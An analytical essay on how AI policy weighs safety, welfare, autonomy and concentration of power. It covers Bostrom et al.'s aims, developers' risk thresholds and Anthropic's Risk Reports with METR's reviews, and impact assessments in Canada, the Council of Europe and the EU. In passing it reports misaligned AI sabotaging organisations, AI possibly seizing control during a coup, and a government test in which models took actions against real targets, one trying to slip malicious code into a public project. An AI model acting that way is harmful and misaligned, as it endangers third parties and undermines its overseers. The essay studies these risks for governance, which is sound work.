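*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) avoids the problem by listing aims without adding them up. It uses four headings to group the aims that deserve extra emphasis if superintelligence is coming.

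| Heading | Aims |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Reasonably fast progress; safe AI; drastic action if the world would otherwise fail to coordinate and face catastrophe; little chaos or conflict |
| Allocation | A share of the benefits for everyone exposed to the risk; at least a little for every widely acceptable value; no needless concentration or reshuffling of wealth and power |
| Population | No mistreatment of digital minds that can suffer; foresight about how many new beings to create |
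| Process | Wisdom and technical understanding; the ability to decide quickly or slow events down; rules that can adapt |

Bostrom and colleagues call their method a "vector field" approach because it gives a direction of change from many starting points. Suppose someone now gives economic equality an importance of *X*. They ask how the special circumstances of superintelligence, *Y*, should change that importance to a new value, *f*<sub>*Y*</sub>(*X*). They look for changes that make sense from many values of *X*.

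If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its current size, 5% of it could pay everyone $40,000 a year. People who care a lot about poverty and people who care only a little could then both support the payment without first proving whose values are right.

One aim on the list, avoiding needless concentration of power, counts against Single. Another, taking drastic action in an emergency, may require a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, or intensive global surveillance. Bostrom and colleagues call for such measures only if a failure to coordinate would otherwise be catastrophic, which suggests keeping something like Single in reserve instead of choosing it now.

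Unlike a fixed weight, a condition of this kind lets the verdict on centralised control change in an emergency. However, someone has to judge when the emergency has begun, and the people best placed to centralise control may also be the ones who decide.

The method doesn't rank Fast, Single and Paced. Fast does best on speed of progress, Single on safety from catastrophe in the narrow sense, and Paced on avoiding needless concentration. Bostrom and colleagues leave concrete proposals to people with particular responsibilities and values. Their list would help someone improve any of the three options, for example by adding a guaranteed share of the benefits to Single, but it wouldn't help her decide how much safety to give up for a wider spread of power.

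### Why concentrated power is bad

An evaluator who needs a ranking has to decide why she objects to concentrated power. The totals below give every remaining dimension equal weight.

| Why it is bad | What goes into the sum | Fast | Single | Paced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In itself | A separate score for spread of power | 240 | 200 | **250** |
| Because it reduces autonomy | Autonomy scores, lowered for the chance of lock-in | 178.8 | **186** | 179.3 |
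| Because it makes a catastrophe more likely | Lock-in as part of the risk of catastrophe | 160 | 90 | **170** |

The autonomy totals are based on the assumption that lock-in would reduce autonomy to zero, so a 10% chance of it takes 4 points off Single's autonomy score of 40. If lock-in counts as a catastrophe, the same 10% chance takes 100 points off Single's safety score, because that score falls 10 points for every percentage point of risk, while the autonomy score cannot fall below zero. Counting lock-in under safety rather than autonomy therefore makes it matter 25 times as much.

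The view that concentrated power is bad in itself is the hardest to test. Someone might object to a project that had complete power over the world even if it could never use that power to harm anyone or restrict their lives. They may think it unfair that a few people hold such power. They may also think that living at another's mercy makes people less free, in which case the objection belongs under autonomy.

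Bostrom and colleagues raise a similar question about political participation. People value it because it brings more information into decisions and protects many different interests. AI might eventually do both better without consulting anyone. Participation could then still be valuable in itself, or it could seem "quaint and perverse" if people's interventions only made things worse.

A simpler argument supports the autonomy view. Bostrom and colleagues think that most people would rather be sure of power over their own life than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of none. The expected number of lives is one in both cases, so this preference suggests that power over one's own life is worth much more than any further power. The argument supports guaranteed rights for everyone, but it is a weaker objection to a project that leaves those rights intact, as long as people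 can rely on them.

Treating concentrated power as a risk factor requires evidence about its effects, which can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. A single project may reduce the danger from racing, which is the assumption behind the 2% for Single. But people planning a coup with AI would have to trust systems that few others could inspect, so their attempt could also let the AI take control.

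Someone who counts lock-in as a catastrophe may also dislike temporary concentration of power. She can then keep a separate score for how widely power is spread, provided she scores it as if lock-in never happens.

Her reason also determines which safeguards would satisfy her. If she objects only to the risk of lock-in, hidden-loyalty checks and shutdown switches that cut Single's lock-in risk from 10% to below 2% would be enough. Single's total risk would then be below 4%, and it would beat Paced. If she objects to concentrated power in itself, she would also care who controls the safeguards, because leaving them to the project's own leaders would keep its power as concentrated as before.

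## Limits and risk-benefit judgements in AI developers' frameworks

An evaluator who fears a catastrophe may be unwilling to risk it for any number of cures. She can instead set a limit on risk and reject every option that exceeds it, whatever its benefits. AI developers promised something like this when they began to publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they test for and how they will respond. At least 12 companies had one by late 2025, more than double the number at the start of that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Some of these frameworks still rely mainly on limits, but Anthropic's now ends in a judgement about whether the benefits justify the risks.

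### Limits, priority rules and the worst category

Only Paced has a risk of catastrophe of at most 5% and a score of at least 20 for spread of power, as long as lock-in counts only in the power score. An evaluator who applies both limits can therefore choose Paced without deciding how many cures a percentage point of risk is worth.

Limits remove options but don't rank the ones that remain. If she drops the requirement on power, Single and Paced both pass, and she needs another rule to choose between them. With the earlier weights that favour welfare, Single scores 58 and Paced 53.5. Fast would score 72, but the limit excludes it.

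A priority rule ranks the dimensions and uses each one only to break ties on those ranked above it. If safety from catastrophe comes first, the rule selects Single, which has the lowest risk at 2%. Exact ties are so rare that the other dimensions would hardly ever matter. For example, if Paced's risk fell to 1.9%, Paced would beat Single even if its welfare score fell to zero.

Treating small differences in risk as ties can make a ranking circular. For example, three versions of Paced might differ only in their risks (3%, 4% and 5%) and welfare scores (40, 50 and 60, respectively). An evaluator ignores risk differences of one percentage point or less and decides those cases by welfare. She prefers the 4% version to the 3% version, and the 5% version to the 4% version. But she prefers the 3% version to the 5% version, because two percentage points is too big a difference to ignore.

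A worst-category rule ranks each option by its lowest score. The lowest scores are 30 for Fast, 10 for Single and 40 for Paced, so Paced comes first. OpenAI used a rule of this form in 2024, when it rated its model GPT-4o "medium" overall because persuasion was borderline medium, although the other three risk categories were low.

The rule makes sense only if a 30 for safety is worse than a 40 for welfare, and anyone using the rule has to defend that comparison between dimensions. If the safety scale ended at a 20% risk instead of 10%, Fast's lowest score would be 60 and Fast would beat Paced. The rule also counts only the worst category, so it rates a model with four medium ratings as no more dangerous than a model with one medium rating.

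### The jump at a limit

Suppose developers make Fast safer and its risk falls from 7% to 5.1%. With equal weights, Fast would now beat Paced by 259 to 250, but its risk still exceeds the 5% limit. At 4.9% it passes and wins with 261. A drop of 0.2 percentage points changes the verdict, which no gain in welfare could have done. Theorists would call this rule discontinuous. Nobody could tell 4.9% from 5.1%, since two good experts can disagree about such a risk by ten percentage points.

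The usual defence of fixed limits is practical. A company that wants to release a model can nearly always argue that the benefits outweigh one more small risk. If it has committed to a limit in advance, everyone can see when it breaks that commitment. Driving at 71 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than at 69, but a speed limit that drivers could exceed whenever they had good reasons would slow few of them down.

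A limit can also be defended on moral grounds. Most of the people whom a catastrophe would kill have not agreed to run the risk, and arguably benefits to others cannot justify imposing more than a certain amount of risk on them. This argument supports having a limit, but not setting it at exactly 5%. A defender can reply that many levels would be reasonable and that society has to pick one, as it does with the voting age.

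Britain's Health and Safety Executive reduces the jump by using two thresholds. It treats an imposed risk of death above about 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable for members of the public, and a risk below about 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. In between, firms must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. A firm just below the upper threshold already faces heavy demands, so crossing it changes less than crossing a single threshold would.

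None of the three options would meet that standard. If Single's 2% covered twenty years and the catastrophe killed everyone, each person would run a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000, ten times the upper line. Anyone who accepts a 5% limit for AI has to believe that AI's benefits, or the dangers of refusing it, justify a far looser rule than the one for factories. So limits don't remove trade-offs altogether, because somebody usually made one when choosing the level.

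A limit also needs a scope, because limiting the risk from each model or company does not limit the total risk to the world. Two independent projects with a 4.9% risk each would both pass, but the chance that at least one of them ended in catastrophe would be about 9.6%.

### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic built its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, around limits. It defined levels of AI capability and the protections each level would need to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place before reaching the next level.

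Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.4 (2026), in force since 8 July, explains the change by arguing that overall risk depends on every developer, so the world might end up less safe if one company paused while others with weak protections carried on. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

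In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that the rewrite broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions, and that the new version is designed above all for flexibility. Anthropic's reason seems real to imitative rivals and leaders alike, but Anthropic also had rivals in 2023, when it made the promise.

The policy covers four threats:

- AI that helps people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon
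- AI that replaces the scarce experts needed to design new ones, with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19
- misaligned AI, meaning systems that act against their developers' intentions, which sabotages an organisation that relies on it and so raises the odds of a later catastrophe
- AI that automates research in key fields quickly enough to threaten international security or upset the global balance of power

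The threshold for automated research is the most exact. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic would also consider it crossed if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and this seemed likely to lead to further acceleration. If effective computing power normally grew 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold at double the speed. In July the company clarified that AI doesn't cross the threshold if it merely offsets a slowdown from other causes, even if progress would have been far slower without it.

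A precisely worded threshold can still be hard to apply. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, and that ruling this out took more subjective assessments than the company would like.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report. In it, the company assesses how much risk remains from each threat after its protections, then assesses the overall risk, and then explains whether, and if so why, it believes the benefits justify the risks. The policy contains no formula for any of these stages. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. They report it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company.

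Some firm commitments remain in an appendix. If Anthropic has a model beyond the research threshold, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. It will stop delaying if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong protections, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and delay until it can. These commitments limit Anthropic only under conditions that it has to judge itself, and it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to be sure.

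### The verdict of February 2026

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under the new policy. It rated the risk from automated research "very low", the risks from sabotage and from known kinds of weapon "very low but not negligible", and the risk from new kinds of weapon "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic concluded that its continued development and deployment of AI "pass a societal cost-benefit test", because the risk from each threat was low and continuing would keep the company in a position to do good.

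Anthropic lists benefits that the rest of the industry would not provide anyway. They include discounts of 70–75% for non-profit organisations, tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days, safety methods that other companies can copy, and its advice to governments. Anthropic does not quantify these benefits or specify how much risk they would offset, but it expects to give them more weight in its reasoning if the risks rise.

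Many of these benefits are reductions in catastrophic risk, so the test partly compares risk with risk, which avoids some of the difficulty of weighing cures against catastrophes. However, Anthropic's success also speeds up its rivals, who learn from its research and want to catch up. Anthropic treats this acceleration as a meaningful caveat that is hard to quantify. If it adds more danger than the company's safety work removes, the test could fail even if all four ratings were right.

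Anthropic uses some arithmetic when it chooses which threats to assess. A note defines expected damages as the sum of each harm's probability multiplied by its size. For example, if sabotage by AI raised the probability of a global catastrophe by 50 percentage points, the sabotage's expected harm would be about half that of the catastrophe. The company sometimes roughly estimates expected damages and sometimes reasons informally, but its final determination includes no such calculation.

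Anthropic also states no rule for combining the four ratings into one. "Low for each threat" seems to follow a rule that the overall rating is the worst of the four, since the worst was "low". But four low risks can add up. If each were 1% and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 3.9%. Readers can't calculate the combined risk for the real ratings because Anthropic attaches no percentage to "low".

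| Step | How Anthropic decides it |
|---|---|
| Which threats to assess | By judgement, using published criteria and sometimes rough estimates of expected damages |
| How high each risk is | By judgement about the evidence |
| How high the risk is overall | By judgement |
| Whether benefits justify the risk | By judgement, without an exchange rate |
| Who approves the verdict | By rule |
| When to delay because of a lead or strong competitors | By rule, once Anthropic judges that the conditions hold |

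The frameworks' rules mostly specify who decides and what they have to publish. They assign no weights, so a critic can't recalculate the verdict with different ones, as she could with a weighted sum. She has to dispute the evidence for one of the ratings instead.

### METR's review of the evidence

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in the February report and concluded that it did not adequately support the rating of "very low". According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because its models had become too good for most of its tests to measure.

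METR thought the survey provided little evidence. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's own research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument did not account for the possibility that AI would speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it automated all of it.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model at the time, supported this, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in any key field. The rating was therefore probably right, but Anthropic had not shown this in its report, and METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone.

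The terms of a review also affect how much it can reassure outsiders. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Under version 3.4 of the policy, full external reviewers must keep confidential information secret but are otherwise free to publish their concerns. Anthropic must commission such a review only when a report covers a model beyond the research threshold and leaves out important information, or when the Trust asks for one.

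### The verdict of August 2026

In its second *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic sets out the argument about misalignment much more formally. It divides the risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that would appear across many situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones. For each type, it considers the probability that the misalignment exists, the harm it would cause, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Multiplying these three quantities for each type and adding the results would give the total risk.

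That is a compensatory formula, but Anthropic fills it in with phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely", which can't be multiplied like numbers. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the arguments about automated research and about weapons are even less formal.

The argument supported a risk rating of "very low", the same as in February. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, Anthropic raised it to "low" anyway, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The main reason, according to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), was a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute ran one challenge 122 times on several models, with their usual safeguards removed and internet access provided. In ten runs, a model took action against real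 targets. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, which included an attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project.

Overriding the formal argument seems right, because an argument that makes such behaviour very unlikely to matter probably leaves something out. The override also confirms that the formula did not decide the rating. Cyberattacks were the biggest reason the verdict changed on one of the four threats in Anthropic's policy, although they are not one of the four themselves.

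The August report also undermined Anthropic's February rating of the risk from known kinds of weapon as "very low". From May 2025 to April 2026, contractors who rated the models' answers used the models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this as more serious than the change to the misalignment rating. About 50,000 people had access, and the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. But it did not know about this gap in one of its main protections when it made the February rating, which it has since revised.

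The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic again concluded that its work passes a cost-benefit test. Judging overall risk by the worst category alone would explain why the higher ratings made no difference, since the worst rating was "low" in both February and August. If Anthropic had added the risks together, the total would have risen and the benefits would have had to outweigh a larger risk.

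The company's estimates for new kinds of weapon show how wide a range of risk the word "low" can cover. According to the same post by thezvi, the company gives each hostile group a 1–10% chance of making a serious attempt, each attempt a 1–10% chance of success, and a successful weapon a 5–20% chance of being used within a decade. Multiplying the high figures gives 1 in 500 for each group, and multiplying the low ones gives 1 in 200,000. With ten such groups, the range is from 1 in 50 to 1 in 20,000 per decade, which matches the overall estimates that thezvi reports.

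The two ends of that range differ by a factor of 400. Anthropic observes that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damages. If the figure is $200 billion and the new weapon would do ten times as much damage as COVID-19, the expected damages are about $400 billion a year at the high end and $1 billion at the low end. These figures cover the whole danger, and Anthropic's models would be responsible for only part of it. Still, a benefit that easily outweighed the low figure might be far smaller than the high one.

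The blogger thezvi thinks several of the estimates are too low, and that Anthropic cannot be objective about whether its own work passes the test. The blogger also doubts that companies will apply their thresholds literally. If a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will probably change the threshold, and if a model is plainly dangerous without crossing one, the company will probably act anyway. This would make individual verdicts more sensible, but it would give up the main practical advantage of a limit, which is that nobody can renegotiate it when a release is due.

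### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU code

OpenAI relied more on limits in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. It tracked biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities, each with a "high" and a "critical" threshold. A model at the high threshold needed sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the critical threshold also needed them during development. The company could not make up for missing safeguards in one category by doing well in another. Axios reported that OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

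The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set "critical capability levels" for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the acceleration of AI research. It also described a more exploratory approach to AI systems that might undermine human control. Reaching one of these thresholds leads to a review, which still requires a judgement about whether the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

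The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, adds a formal step for accepting risk. Companies that sign it must assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company defines measurable tiers, normally based on what a model can do, including at least one that its model has not reached. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin. It may go ahead only if it finds every risk acceptable.

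This is a set of limits joined by "and", like the two that left only Paced. But each company proposes its own tiers and has to justify them, so two companies could put the limit for the same danger in different places. (The rights assessments that the EU's AI Act requires from some users of AI are a separate exercise.)

| Framework | Harms with thresholds or tiers | Autonomy | Power concentration |
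|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Known and new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | None | One reason for the threshold on automated research |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | None | None |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research | Partly, through manipulation | None of its own |
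| EU code, July 2025 | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation | Partly, through manipulation | A risk to consider, with no tier required in every case |

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion, a risk closely related to people's autonomy, but the company stopped tracking it in 2025. The manipulation thresholds at Google DeepMind and in the EU code protect only part of autonomy. They might catch a model that could change the beliefs of whole populations, but would be less likely to catch people gradually losing influence without any single model manipulating them.

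Anthropic comes closest to a threshold for concentrated power, because it worries that automated research could upset the balance of power within and between countries. It recommends that developers that reach that stage prevent even their own chief executives from bypassing the rules on how people may use the models. That would make it harder for a chief executive to plan a coup with the company's systems. But a company could meet all of these recommendations and still become far more powerful than any government.

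Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) discusses some of the outcomes missing from its risk policy. The report's five headings include stronger democracy, greater prosperity and benefits that reach everyone. These topics are close to power concentration and welfare, but the risk policy has no step in which a bad result under one of those headings would stop a release.

### Equating deaths with dollars

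Several frameworks and laws define a catastrophe by either casualties or economic damage. OpenAI's 2025 framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. If 1,000 deaths corresponded to $100 billion, each death would count as much as $100 million of damage, ten times the value that US agencies use. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from one incident, or more than $1 billion of damage, which implies about $20 million per death or serious injury.

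These definitions may not be meant to set an exchange rate between deaths and dollars, only two thresholds that both sound catastrophic. The word "or" also produces results that no exchange rate would. An incident that killed 40 people and did $900 million of damage would fall short of both of California's thresholds. At $20 million a death, the total would be $1.7 billion, well over the damage threshold.

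Anthropic avoids such figures in its policy and uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. This prevents odd results in borderline cases, but it leaves Anthropic to decide which harms are large enough to count.

### Marginal risk

A company can also defend a dangerous model by pointing out that its rivals' models are dangerous anyway. Suppose seven companies each add one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, making up Fast's 7% (adding the risks is a slight simplification). Each company stays within a 2% limit on the risk it adds. If one stopped, the total would fall only to 6%, still above a 5% limit for the world. Each can therefore truthfully argue that stopping alone would not make the world acceptably safe, and if all seven reason this way, none will stop.

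Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company could relax its own requirements if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

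Anthropic reports both "marginal" and "absolute" risk. In its February report, marginal risk is the danger its systems add to that from other developers' systems, and absolute risk is the danger the world would face if all developers had similar models and practices. For example, a company could have a marginal risk of 1% and an absolute risk of 7%. Reporting absolute risk stops a company from looking safe merely because it is one of many developers.

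The *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets extra requirements for cases where the absolute risk is high and Anthropic wants to go ahead partly because its marginal risk is lower. The company must describe how its models and protections compare with its competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report, instead of only hearing about it afterwards.

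This makes the decision harder to make quietly, but it sets no level of risk at which the answer must be no. It also does not apply while Anthropic considers the absolute risk low, so the people who rate the risk determine whether they need the extra approval.

Limiting the total risk would require a regulator with authority over all seven companies. Anthropic accepts much of this, writing in its policy that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers publish a risk report at least every six months, but added that transparency alone is not enough for advanced AI. A regulator could set the limit at 5% and require at least two of the seven companies to stop, or all seven to become safer. It would then have to decide which,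 and the companies' own risk estimates would be a poor basis for that decision.

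## Scoring and balancing in impact assessments

AI developers judge their own models, but governments have separate procedures for organisations that use AI systems, such as a ministry that wants software to help decide who gets a benefit. Canada's procedure adds up points using a published formula. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, describes what to rate but leaves the formula to the user. The EU's AI Act requires a written assessment but contains no formula.

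### Canada's points system

Canadian federal departments must fill in a questionnaire before they use any system, tool or statistical model to make or support a decision about a member of the public, according to guidance from the Government of Canada (2025). The questionnaire, called the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation (measures that reduce the risk). Each area has a maximum number of points.

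| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk areas** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation areas** | **41** | **77** |

The impact questions come closest to welfare and autonomy. They cover rights and freedoms, equality, dignity, privacy, autonomy, health, economic interests and the natural environment, as well as how long a decision's effects last and whether they are reversible.

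A department adds up its risk points, then deducts 15% from the total if it has at least 80% of the mitigation points. It expresses the result as a percentage of 169. A result of up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), 26–50% is Level II (moderate), 51–75% is Level III (high) and anything above 75% is Level IV (very high).

Suppose a department wants a system that helps decide which people lose a disability benefit. Mistakes would be serious, lasting and hard to undo, so the system gets all 52 points for impact. Another 38 points from the other risk areas bring its score to 90, or 53% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III, "high impact". The department's answers about mitigation then earn 62 of 77 points, just over 80%. This lowers the system's score to 76.5, or 45%, and moves it to Level II, "moderate impact", even though its effect on people's rights still has the highest possible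 score.

The department's 62 mitigation points were the minimum needed for the deduction, and 77 points would not have increased it. The department could also have qualified without any points for consultation, because the other mitigation questions, which cover data quality, fair procedures and privacy, are worth 67 points. Those measures are worthwhile, but better data doesn't make the loss of a benefit easier to reverse.

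The risk areas can also offset one another, as in any weighted sum. A system with all 52 points for impact and none elsewhere would score 31% and be at Level II. A system with no points for impact and the maximum everywhere else would score 69% and be at Level III. No real system is likely to look like either, but the examples show how much the label depends on things other than the effect on people, such as the questions about data, which carry more points than the questions about impact.

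This approach has a reasonable defence. The deduction is small, and a system with all 169 risk points would stay at Level IV after it. The level also determines which safeguards the government requires, including the type of peer review and the degree of human involvement in decisions, rather than whether a department may use the system. A department that already has good safeguards may need fewer extra ones. But the safeguards that earn the deduction need not be the ones that the lower level relaxes. A department might get points for protecting personal data and, as a result, face weaker requirements for human involvement.

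One of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, completed under an older version of the questionnaire, covers a system that helps officials manage their claims workload. The system scored 30, which put it at Level I, the lowest level, which required no peer review and no notice to the people affected.

Under the Canadian rule, departments must choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, where an unknown safeguard earns no points, but incautious for risk questions, where a department that has not found out how its system affects disabled people scores lower than one that has found a problem. Departments first complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when they know least, although they must repeat it before the system goes into use. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model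 of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) argues that some harms from AI are so uncertain that nobody can calculate their probability or size. The Canadian rule would give many of these harms low risk scores.

A warning that other answers can't cancel would avoid some of these problems. The Government of the Netherlands' *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022) consists of questions for a team to discuss, with red print marking where an answer means that an algorithm may be problematic or carry serious risks. A team can still go ahead after a red warning, but good answers to other questions don't remove it.

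### Severity and probability in HUDERIA

HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's voluntary impact assessment method, covers effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The organisation's Committee of Ministers approved the method in February 2025 (Council of Europe, *HUDERIA Méthodologie et modèle*, 2026) and a first set of supporting materials a year later (Council of Europe, *HUDERIA Model*, 2026).

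The Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) gives four variables for rating each harm:

- scale, or how serious the harm would be
- scope, or how many people it would affect and for how long
- reversibility, or how far those people could get back to where they were before
- probability

The first three make up the harm's severity. The method has no fixed rule for combining them with one another or with probability. Users may adopt a formula, a matrix or written rules, and the authorities or the project team make the final choice. The method gives only loose guidance on how to combine the factors. For human rights, the combination may account for both grave harms to few people and mild harms to many. For democracy and the rule of law, it may give particular attention to widespread and long-lasting effects.

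Suppose two teams assess a system that helps social workers decide which families to investigate. Both use scales from 1 to 4, where 4 is worst, and they agree on every rating.

| Harm | Scale | Scope | Difficulty of reversing | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children wrongly taken into care | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Family records open to staff who don't need them | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The first team averages the three severity ratings and multiplies by probability. The children get 3 × 2 = 6 and the records get 2.67 × 3 = 8, so the team deals with the records first. The second team thinks a grave harm shouldn't count for less because it affects few people. It multiplies the higher of scale and difficulty of reversing by probability, and uses scope only to break ties. The children now get 4 × 2 = 8 and the records 2 × 3 = 6, so this team deals with the children first. Both teams have followed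 the method, but the ratings they multiplied only express an order.

Leaving the rule open makes sense for a method that has to work in many countries and for many kinds of system. But readers can't compare two teams' results without knowing which rules the teams used. A team that knows its ratings before it picks a rule can also pick the one that gives the answer it wants, so it would be better to choose the rule before rating.

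HUDERIA combines two tests for deciding whether to build or use a system at all. The first is whether the benefits outweigh the risks. This test is compensatory, but HUDERIA does not specify how much benefit offsets a given risk. The second is whether the use is incompatible with respect for human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This test is a limit, so a system could fail it however large its benefits.

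HUDERIA's instructions for dealing with harms leave less room for benefits to offset harms than adding up scores would. Teams should prefer to avoid a harm, then to reduce it, then to restore people to their earlier position, and only then to compensate them. Paying people for lost rights is thus the last choice even if they would accept the money, whereas an economist might count a fully compensated harm as no loss. Teams also have to consider which groups would suffer the gravest effects, so a low average harm should not hide a severe harm to a minority.

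### Article 27 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act makes some users of AI carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty falls on public bodies and on private firms that provide public services, with an exception for systems used in critical infrastructure. It also falls on anyone who uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price their life or health insurance. The text of the Future of Life Institute's *Article 27* requires the assessment to contain:

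- the processes in which the organisation will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the kinds of people and groups likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how people will oversee the system
- what the organisation will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints

The organisation then reports the results to a national regulator and updates them when something changes. Article 27 contains no scale for the risks, no rule for adding them up and no level at which the organisation has to stop, so the assessment only describes the risks, and somebody else has to reach a verdict. A bank could complete the assessment by listing a serious risk of discrimination and describing its complaints procedure. It still wouldn't be free to discriminate, because other parts of the Act and other laws apply to it.

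It also leaves open what counts as a serious effect on a right. Malgieri and Santos, in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, find terms such as "risk to fundamental rights" inherently ambiguous. FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, has asked for clear and consistent guidance on doing these assessments.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It changed only two paragraphs of Article 27 and left the list and the range of organisations as they were. An organisation can now refer to relevant parts of a data protection assessment it has already done, or copy them in. The European Commission's AI Office must provide a questionnaire template that allows for this.

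The larger change delays the start of the duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The template could matter more than the amendment, because a questionnaire with tick boxes for "low" and "high" would introduce a scale that the law lacks.

### Suitability, necessity and balancing

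Lawyers already have a way to judge a measure that restricts a right for the sake of something else. It is called proportionality, and courts in Germany, Canada and many other countries use versions of it. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, set out the three requirements of EU law:

1. The measure is suitable, meaning that it does enough to achieve a legitimate aim.
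2. It is necessary, meaning that nothing less restrictive would work equally well.
3. It is balanced, meaning that its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

These steps apply three kinds of rule in sequence. Suitability is a limit that requires a minimum level of effectiveness. Necessity works like dominance, since it removes a measure when another is at least as effective and less burdensome. Balancing is a trade-off, applied only to measures that pass the first two steps.

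Suppose a government in the world of Fast proposes a law that would create Single. The law is suitable, because it would cut the risk of catastrophe from 7% to 2%. To test whether it is necessary, a court would look for a milder alternative that works equally well. Paced does better than Single on both autonomy and spread of power, but it leaves a 3% risk, so strictly it doesn't work equally well, and the law passes this test. If better research brought Paced's risk down to 2%, the law would fail, and nobody would have to decide how much autonomy a percentage point of risk is worth.

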